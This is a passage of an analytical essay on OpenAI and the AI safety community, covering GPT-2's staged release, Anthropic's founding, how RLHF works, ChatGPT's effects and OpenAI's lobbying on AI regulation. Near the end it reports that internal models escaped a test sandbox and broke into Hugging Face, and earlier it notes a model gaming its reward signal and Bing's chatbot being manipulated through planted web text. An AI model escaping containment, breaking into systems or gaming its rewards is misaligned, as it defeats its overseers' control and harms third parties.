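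Amodei gave Hao his explanation in 2019, before GPT-3 and before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent it later to excuse his wealth. That is some evidence of sincerity, though people can also rationalise in advance. A better test is whether the argument ever gave anyone a reason to stop. "We need a model strong enough to study" sets a limit in principle, but nobody seems to have said how strong was strong enough, and a more capable model would always be a better subject for research. Since the argument would permit every next step, it can't have determined how far OpenAI went. Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he objects to entrusting power to the people who did it.

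### Holding back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and released a much smaller version of it. It withheld the full model, its training data and its training code, because people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or flood social media with abuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an "experiment" and admitted some doubt about whether it was right. More broadly, OpenAI wanted AI researchers to discuss when they should withhold their work, as biologists and computer security experts already did.

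This was an attempt to influence the whole field. OpenAI could not stop others from copying GPT-2, and acknowledged that some already had the skill. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. It also urged governments to track the progress and effects of AI more systematically. If other laboratories had followed its example, a young organisation would have changed one of the strongest habits in AI research, publishing nearly everything.

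Researchers and policy staff wrote the announcement together. They included Radford, Wu, Sutskever and both Amodeis, along with Clark and Miles Brundage from the policy staff. Among those thanked for comments on drafts were Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board, and Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Commenting on a draft is a small favour and doesn't prove that either of them agreed with it, but it does show that OpenAI consulted people close to the safety community on a decision that affected its reputation.

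Researchers immediately argued about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), posted the next day by the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention. The post did not claim to know what OpenAI should have done, and it agreed that judging the danger required people from several fields. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI. It answered critics who had compared GPT-2 with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

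OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile it gave selected partners early access. The partners it listed included a centre at the Middlebury Institute that studied how terrorists might use the model, a University of Oregon group that looked for bias, and a University of Texas group that tried to detect the model's writing. OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

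The GPT-3 paper later reported that OpenAI's researchers had watched forums where people discussed disinformation and fraud. After the GPT-2 announcement they saw plenty of talk about misuse, which rose and fell with media coverage, but few experiments and no successful use. GPT-2 was probably too unreliable to be worth a criminal's trouble. Staged release is a less likely explanation, because the full model had already been public for half a year when the paper came out.

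The experiment did establish staged release as an option for laboratories. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford survey, described the method as an attempt to buy time and recommended that outsiders audit models during the delay. But it warned that when a company chooses who gets early access, researchers may fear losing that access if they publish something unflattering, and it proposed that a neutral board choose instead. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, noted that some experts still recommended staged release. She also noted that it can fail, as when Stability AI first offered only hosted access to its image generator and someone leaked the model 12 days later.

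OpenAI never made GPT-3's parameters public. It sold access through its own servers from June 2020 and licensed the model to Microsoft that September. Keeping the parameters private let OpenAI cut off people who misused GPT-3 and charge others for access. From then on, outsiders could no longer tell from OpenAI's secrecy alone whether it was protecting the public or its income, and it probably meant to do both.

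### The departure that produced Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and former colleagues founded Anthropic. The founders included his sister Daniela, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown, who was first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Chris Olah, who studied what goes on inside neural networks. At least eight of GPT-3's 31 authors joined the new company early on. OpenAI lost the leaders of both the scaling-laws paper and GPT-3, along with much of its safety leadership.

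Amodei has denied the popular story that he and his colleagues left OpenAI because of Microsoft or because they disliked commerce. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he pointed out that he had built GPT-3 and been involved in selling it. He said the disagreement was about how to do such things, and that he thought it better to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's. In 2023 he had told Fortune that, after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI strongly believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scaling was not enough without work on safety.

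Amodei's private notes were harsher. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker investigation, quotes his conclusion that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Altman told the magazine that his own "vibes" didn't match much of traditional AI safety. The public and private accounts are compatible, since Amodei could accept a deal with Microsoft, and even help to sell GPT-3, while distrusting Altman, who was in charge of both.

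Anthropic kept the argument for scaling. Its first paper, which Ngo quotes, was about training a general-purpose language assistant as a way to study alignment. The researchers wrote that the lack of highly capable general-purpose systems had once been an excuse for not working on the problem itself, but that such systems now existed and it was time to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo finds this absurd, since they were building the predecessor of Claude, Anthropic's commercial chatbot, to have something to align. He also thinks Amodei's early racing for OpenAI helped create the danger that Amodei now says Anthropic must race to deal with.

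The team that left OpenAI to found Anthropic had worked on both safety and capabilities, while Radford and Sutskever, who had begun the GPT project, stayed. If OpenAI and the safety community had been separate groups that merely shared an office, one would expect the safety researchers to have left without the capabilities researchers. Some of the safety community's funders backed Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of work on AI risk, led its first big funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Other safety-minded people kept joining OpenAI, including Ngo and Jan Leike, who came from DeepMind in 2021. Christiano left that year too, but for his own nonprofit.

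That looks more like a shared base splitting than two separate groups parting. But the split was uneven. The people who left had their skills, their reputations and one another, while OpenAI kept GPT-3, the Microsoft contract and the computers, with Altman still in charge.

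## Did RLHF and ChatGPT make the safety community stronger?

When Amodei's group left to found Anthropic, OpenAI kept reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that its safety researchers had been developing since 2017. OpenAI used RLHF to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which made the company famous and got far more people to think about what AI might do. RLHF gave safety researchers some control over how OpenAI's models talked, but there is little sign that it gave them more say over what the company did.

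### How RLHF works

GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, not to do what people ask. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. It replied with three more writing assignments, none about a frog. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 they had trained with RLHF, wrote the story.

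The researchers began with ordinary supervised training. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to thousands of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. RLHF then added three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine at a time. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs in which one answer beat another.
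2. Researchers use these pairs to train a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The scores are meant to predict people's choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is:

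P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, this comes to 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or 73%. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would also give 73%, because only the gap matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. The reward model's error on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A in this example, the error is 0.31. If the person picks B, it is 1.31, and training changes the scores more.

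The reward model only approximates what people like, so a language model trained too hard on its scores will end up with answers that score well and read badly. To prevent this, the researchers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

reward = score − β × ln(p_new / p_start)

Here p_start is the probability that the supervised model would give a particular answer, p_new is the probability now, and β sets how strict the penalty is. If training has made an answer twice as likely, the penalty is 0.69β. The model can still change a lot, but only where the higher score outweighs the penalty.

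In slides from a course on RLHF, Lambert writes that the comparisons add a judgment of the whole response and a contrast with a worse one, while imitation only gives the model good examples to copy. Lambert still considers supervised training a necessary foundation.

### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

RLHF began as an answer to a safety problem. People often know what they want from a machine but can't write it down as a formula, and a machine that follows a badly written formula may do something nobody wanted. Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom and Russell on this danger. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. After about an hour of human judgments, a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown worked at OpenAI, and their co-authors Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at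 DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded. Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he had considered using computer-generated judgments, but Amodei, then his manager, talked him into using real people.

Christiano wanted to try the method on language models, but a prototype he made with Alec Radford in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the team's first results and called learning rewards from language "a key to making RL practical and safe". Its eight authors included Amodei, Christiano, Irving, Radford and Jeffrey Wu. After 60,000 comparisons, their model wrote summaries that the judges liked, but did so by copying whole sentences. The researchers suspected that the judges were relying on simple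 rules of thumb, which the model had learned to satisfy. This was a small, harmless case of the kind of failure they worried about in stronger systems.

Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on the comparisons and then trained the language model. They could repeat these steps. Christiano thought the method was now ready for products, and some of the team began that work, eventually under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, replaced him. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team, led by Lowe and Leike. Christiano, Wu and Amanda Askell also co-wrote the paper.

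John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, came to chatbots mainly from reinforcement learning, though he had written a safety paper with Amodei. He pioneered the algorithm that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. In 2021 he was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web and answer questions with references (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that Schulman defended it as alignment research, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. This argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Wu and William Saunders.

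OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The launch post (OpenAI, 2022) called it a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with slightly different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Schulman as having led ChatGPT's creation. Schulman's name comes first in the credits, which list more than 80 people, including Hilton, Lowe and Leike.

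In his LessWrong exchange with Habryka in July 2024, Ngo listed work by safety-minded people on projects that led to ChatGPT, and the project credits support his account. Ngo and Christiano disagree about how much the work mattered.

### Would supervised training have done as well?

Christiano published his defence of RLHF two months after ChatGPT's launch. He argued that RLHF was not very important to companies' revenue at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well and other tricks could fix the obvious problems. In the comments he added that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. He thought it succeeded mostly because it was built for ordinary users, it was easy to try, and most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved.

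Ngo replied with the best-known result from the InstructGPT work. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, more than 100 times as many. Citing the paper's chart of human ratings, Ngo added that the larger model had also had supervised training. Ngo misread the chart, which compares all the other models with a supervised model with 175 billion parameters, but the model that lost to the small InstructGPT was plain GPT-3. The small model had had both supervised training and RLHF, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

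The same chart does separate them for models of equal size. Plain GPT-3 did worst, adding a few well-chosen examples to the prompt helped, supervised training helped more, and RLHF did best. The table uses figures from Ouyang and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues to show how often people preferred a model that had learned from comparisons. All the models have 175 billion parameters.

| Trained on comparisons | Compared with | Preferred |
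|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| InstructGPT | The supervised model | 73% |
| WebGPT with reinforcement learning | Supervised WebGPT | 58% |
| WebGPT choosing the best of 64 answers | Supervised WebGPT | 68% |

The 71% and 73% come from separate comparisons with overlapping margins of error, so they don't show that prompting beat supervised training. In the last row, the supervised model generated 64 answers and the reward model selected one, with no reinforcement learning.

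These figures count against Christiano's "nearly as well", at least for InstructGPT, because a model that wins 73% of the time has a clear advantage. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, suggested to Ngo that the headline result was probably inflated, because the contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data. Ouyang and colleagues had tested this by hiring new judges, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But supervised training depends heavily on its examples. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, it did slightly worse than when they used their own contractors' answers. OpenAI might have narrowed the gap by paying for more and better dialogues.

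Christiano had other evidence in mind, from two similar models that OpenAI sold developers access to in 2022. Text-davinci-002 had only supervised training, while text-davinci-003 also had RLHF. In the comparisons he had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Other commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that the models might also differ in other ways, and that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the model answers people rated highest, so human preferences had already shaped it. A small gap suggests that the reinforcement learning algorithm mattered less than people assumed, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have done without people's judgments of the model's answers.

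Habryka saw Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known as Sydney, as a natural experiment. It produced what Ngo calls "fairly unhinged outputs" in early 2023, and the writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF was the difference between a product that a company could sell and one that it couldn't. But this argument depends on Gwern's guess, and one commenter who accepted the guess thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older supervised models didn't. Users could also manipulate Sydney by planting text on web pages it would read.

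Another commenter suggested that RLHF may improve good answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones, and that fear of bad answers often decides whether a company releases a product. This fits most of the evidence. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had expected RLHF to be too simple to work, but after DeepMind tried it on a chatbot called Sparrow, he said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Christiano was probably right that the free chat window attracted so many users, but he seems to have underestimated how much RLHF did to make the chatbot fit to release.

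### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, largely because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano at first found this unreasonable because he thought people would have noticed how good language models had become anyway, by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. In the exchange that followed on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka explained that he put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that.

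They differed more about how much ChatGPT had sped up AGI. Christiano guessed that AGI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka put the figure at 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano later estimated that all his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He placed himself among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but outside the top ten. All of these estimates are informed guesses.

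Much depends on who would have developed RLHF otherwise. Christiano thought somebody certainly would have. He gave the example of Schulman, who he said wanted to make useful things and would have built something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have stopped if people had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted it. Habryka asked for an example of an RLHF team at an organisation that Christiano's circle hadn't influenced, and excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow doesn't qualify either, because Irving led the work. Safety researchers therefore brought RLHF to all three leading laboratories. They were early, but we can't tell from this how long others would have taken.

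Christiano also applied the overhang argument to RLHF. He reasoned that if nobody made language models easy to use, people would keep underestimating them, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He preferred that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because spending that starts low can rise very fast. He also expected most useful safety research to happen when systems were close to being dangerous, so time gained earlier was worth less. One reader asked whether it would be better to go slowly now and also decide not to rush later.

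Ngo objects that progress builds on itself, so earlier work usually leads to more progress later unless something else limits it. Christiano applied the argument to RLHF, public awareness and investment in language models, which left little except chips that could limit later progress. Ngo points out that AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Early public awareness of AI did not prevent a surge in spending, though later awareness might have caused a sharper one.

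Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the argument too. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help to relieve a compute overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power that was dangerous according to the argument. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives, but Altman could also have changed his mind when chips ran short. In either case, Altman had used an argument from the safety community to justify going faster, then did the opposite of what it implied he should do.

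### Who gained from ChatGPT

ChatGPT brought OpenAI users and money. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, and knew of no consumer app that had grown faster. Microsoft's commitment to OpenAI reached about $13 billion by 2023, although, as Christiano rightly pointed out, investors also valued the company for GPT-4 and its tools for writing code and making images. Altman received most of the public credit. In the headline of *The inside story of ChatGPT*, Fortune described how he had built "the world's hottest technology" with Microsoft's billions.

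The alignment team did gain, but more narrowly. The people who instruct the human judges strongly influence how an RLHF model behaves, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained InstructGPT partly on their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and decided the hard cases. They had also shown that alignment research could be commercially valuable, which is a strong argument to a company for funding a safety team. The RLHF run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed, and RLHF helped OpenAI's customers more than making a model 100 times larger.

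But it was an argument for a particular kind of safety work. During training, the researchers told their judges to put helpfulness first, and InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when it could cause harm. Ngo says that much of what laboratories called safety then turned into "product safety", or less charitably "brand safety", meaning keeping a chatbot from embarrassing its maker. Christiano had wanted RLHF to lead to something more ambitious, such as having AI systems debate each other so that people could judge work too difficult to check alone. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research of this kind, and neither went very well.

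Christiano concedes part of this. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. He admits that researchers could have left RLHF for other people to develop and spent the time on ideas that worked with smaller models. He considers this the best argument that his work did little good. He still thinks RLHF had to come first, because nobody would have taken the harder problems seriously while the easy ones remained unsolved.

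ChatGPT also gave the safety community a much larger audience. Christiano thought an earlier "wakeup" might be good, and one of his readers expected a frightened public to take AGI more seriously and support regulation. But ChatGPT also drew the attention of competitors. Apart from the lost time, Habryka worried most that Microsoft and Google were now both fully committed to AI, because he considered them much less careful than the leaders of the existing AGI laboratories. Safety people had joined those laboratories to influence the front-runners, and they now had more companies to influence.

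The launch of ChatGPT is the clearest test of whether the safety community had a say over OpenAI. Ngo, who worked there, can't recall how the team justified the launch in safety terms, but expects they thought somebody else would do it if they didn't. Anthropic, one of the most likely candidates, had chosen not to release its own chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out, and Ngo gives it credit for that. He calls the outcome "a colossal coordination failure", because the people at each laboratory who might have launched first also said they cared about alignment. If OpenAI and the safety community had been a single bloc, they could have agreed to wait.

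ChatGPT's success also didn't give safety researchers a stronger claim on OpenAI's resources. Their largest gain after ChatGPT was the superalignment team, which Leike and Sutskever led from mid-2023, but its members said it got only a small fraction of the computing power OpenAI had promised. Schulman later moved to Anthropic, where Stanford HAI's *ChatGPT and the Art of Post-Training* lists him as a researcher. Christiano had left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT came out, and he had no vote there until he joined its nonprofit's board in September 2026.

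## Whose aims did OpenAI's campaigning on AI regulation serve?

ChatGPT made Altman the AI executive whom American senators most wanted to hear from. In May 2023 he asked them to license the most powerful AI models, which many people in the AI safety community also wanted. But when lawmakers in Europe and California drafted rules, OpenAI tried to weaken or stop them, while safety groups tried to get them passed. OpenAI moved back towards the safety groups' position in August 2026, after two of its models had escaped from a test environment. By then its president had given tens of millions of dollars to a campaign against state AI laws.

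### Altman's proposals before OpenAI

Altman wrote about the danger of AI before he had an AI company to promote. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from early 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. A 2023 forum post, *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, recommended his account as one of the clearest by anyone at an AGI company.

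In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman wanted governments to regulate the technology and thought the United States would need a new agency to do it. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but not how they did it. Past some checkpoint, the law might require developers to work on computers without a network connection, let outsiders review parts of their code, and have a human approve each round of self-improvement. He doubted that such safeguards would prevent anything except accidental errors, but thought they were worth trying. He was not worried that a little regulation would make American companies lose their lead.

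People in the safety community read drafts of this before it was published. Altman thanked Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser (who then ran MIRI) and Dario Amodei ("especially Dario") for doing so. OpenAI did not exist yet, and Open Philanthropy's grant was two years away, so the bargain Tyre described cannot explain this agreement. The agreement is the best evidence that Altman once wanted what the safety community wanted from governments.

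Altman may also have had a selfish reason to want regulation. He hoped it would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and within a few months he was proposing to Musk a laboratory that would reach AGI before Google. If he already expected to be one of the good guys, he could have wanted such rules because they would help him.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2023

In February 2023, OpenAI promised in *Planning for AGI and beyond* to operate as if the risks of AGI were existential. It supported independent audits before new systems were released, and said that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used in training. Safety groups wanted both, and Christiano's Alignment Research Center was already developing tests for dangerous abilities. Altman had also asked a severe critic in the safety community to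 comment on a draft, and the critic concluded that Altman had reworded some sentences to accommodate more views without changing his mind about the main disagreements.

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists asked as soon as climate change became a real threat. He thought this would be a very good statement, but the company would still be pumping oil. OpenAI had argued that society needed time to adapt to each new system. Alexander pointed out that this was an argument for releasing one system, then waiting until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

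Alexander's advice was nevertheless to thank OpenAI and then try to hold it to its word. FTX had recently collapsed after its founder published many well-written statements about doing good, and Alexander wished he had been more suspicious. Someone who saw OpenAI as on his side would not have written this way. But he also thought OpenAI's example might move other laboratories, so he had a reason to encourage it.

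Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the Senate hearing on 16 May shows Altman readily agreeing to be regulated. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like his should need a licence, he answered that OpenAI had been calling for this. He said he would be "enthusiastic" about an agency to issue the licences, and thought it should clearly be able to take them away. He also wanted international standards, and suggested that America could use its hold over the supply of chips to persuade other countries to adopt them.

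Not all companies took this line. Christina Montgomery, IBM's witness, did not think the country needed a new agency and would accept licences only for some uses. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". After the hearing, its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. But Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* argued that a company that expects regulation anyway might as well seem to welcome it and help shape it.

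Many people in the AI safety community supported licensing, but they also asked for measures that OpenAI would not accept. In March the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Altman did not sign it. A pause would have stopped OpenAI first, because it was the leading laboratory, whereas licensing would let it carry on as long as it passed the tests.

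Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. They wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. That exemption counts against the charge that OpenAI wanted to stifle small competitors with regulation. But Kevin Drum pointed out on his blog Jabberwocking that it would also cover the products OpenAI was then selling. He reckoned the only systems they proposed to regulate were most of two decades away.

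### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Sutskever, Mira Murati and one of OpenAI's outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, as well as the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic.

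Brockman did not sign, although he had put his name to the proposal for an international authority eight days earlier. Some people in the safety community thought he had deliberately not signed. A missing signature is poor evidence of anyone's opinion, but it became more interesting two years later, when Brockman emerged as a leading donor to the campaign against state regulation.

Here OpenAI's leaders and the safety community wanted the same thing, partly because the sentence committed its signatories to so little. It did not call for a licence, an audit or a pause, and a signatory could oppose every AI bill without contradicting the statement. Both sides still gained from it. The signatures of people building AI made it harder to dismiss the safety community's main worry as science fiction, and OpenAI looked candid about its own product.

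### From principles to bills

OpenAI had been lobbying against a strict rule for some months before Altman's testimony. The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In September 2022 OpenAI told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically fall into that class, because the risk depended on how people used them. *Time* published documents about the lobbying in June 2023, and OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views and that it continued to support the EU's goal of making AI safe. The text that the European Parliament approved that month left out the automatic classification and put lighter duties on the makers of large models.

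The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, had lobbied for the law to bind the developers of general-purpose models as well as the businesses that used them. OpenAI's argument is defensible, since the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. But it is hard to reconcile with the reason Altman gave senators for licensing models, which was that the models themselves might endanger humanity.

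A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, provided a clearer test. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety's political arm helped sponsor the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed it in a letter that August, arguing that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that Kwon had not criticised any particular provision.

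Anthropic won amendments to the bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote publicly that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that it was being considered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against a simple version of the bootlegger theory, in which big companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. The bill would have burdened OpenAI and its largest rivals but left most small firms alone, because few start-ups could spend $100 million on training one model. OpenAI seems to have cared more about avoiding costs and lawsuits than about imposing them on competitors.

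Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, before a different committee and under a president who wanted fewer rules. He said it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model, and asked for a single light-touch federal framework. Two years earlier, he had told Graham that an agency should be able to take away a company's licence. Safety groups had changed their positions far less. Altman might reply that competition from China had become more serious since 2023, but Graham had raised China that year too, and Altman had answered that some set of controls had to have "global effect".

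### Election money and subpoenas

By the summer of 2025, OpenAI was trying to stop states from regulating AI separately. Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, wrote sympathetically about a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws (Forlini, 2026). In August he sent Newsom an open letter arguing, according to Kim (2026), that California should pass no AI law that could drive start-ups away. The bill at issue was SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that required the largest developers to publish their safety measures, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Safety groups and Anthropic supported it, and Newsom signed it in September.

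That same August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group wanted one national framework instead of state laws. Brockman personally gave it tens of millions of dollars, Forlini reported. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Marc Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president were now funding the same campaign, two years after Andreessen had cast AI executives as the bootleggers.

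Safety-minded donors funded a rival network, Public First, which two former members of Congress had set up to support candidates who favoured AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to one of its groups in February 2026. Brockman and the safety community were now paying for advertisements on opposite sides of the same question, which made them opponents by both of Ngo's tests, open conflict and shared policies.

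While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI also subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. They included the Future of Life Institute, a small watchdog called the Midas Project, and Encode, which had helped to sponsor SB 1047 and supported SB 53. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, who had also helped to write *Not for Private Gain*, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening with a subpoena that covered his private messages about SB 53. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

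Kwon answered that Encode had intervened in court on Musk's side, that subpoenas were a normal part of a lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, who ran the Midas Project, denied that Musk was behind their groups. Kwon's reply explains the questions about Musk better than the request for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so. His objection suggests that some people inside OpenAI still didn't see these groups as enemies.

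### The reversal of 2026

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that none of this fell under the disclosure rules in California's law. OpenAI itself revealed the break-in.

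On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and protect against cyberattacks throughout a model's development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law. The request was also closer to Altman's 2015 proposal that safeguards apply while companies were still building a system.

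Safety groups had long wanted the law to cover models before release, because a dangerous model can do harm even if it is never released. OpenAI and its critics again both supported this policy, but OpenAI's proposed wording was narrow. It described an incident much like the one that had just embarrassed the company, and would not obviously cover a model that deceived its developers or sabotaged their work without breaking into anyone else's computers.

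Lehane now promoted what he called "reverse federalism", which Kim explains as having states adopt the main safety standards first so that Congress can build a national standard from them. Congress had not passed a national framework, and by October three states (California, New York and Illinois) had laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most powerful models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. The new strategy had practical advantages for a company that couldn't prevent state laws, because it could help to write them and make them more alike.

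OpenAI helped write another in September. Adam's Law, named after a California teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, requires chatbot companies to provide crisis support, check users' ages and offer parental controls. It also makes them liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against certain harms. Forlini reports that OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors, sometimes heatedly, and then welcomed the result. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part, and Anthropic secured an exemption on the ground that it doesn't allow users under 18. So OpenAI was not the only company shaping rules to suit itself. The law also has little bearing on the safety community's own agenda, because it deals with harm to children and vulnerable users, not human extinction.

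Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, compared the new strategy with the super PAC. OpenAI was asking California for a tougher law while groups that its president helped to fund were spending heavily to override state laws. She thought the positions were compatible when judged by "who holds the pen", since a company might welcome a state or federal law it had drafted, or a federal law that cancelled the state laws it disliked.

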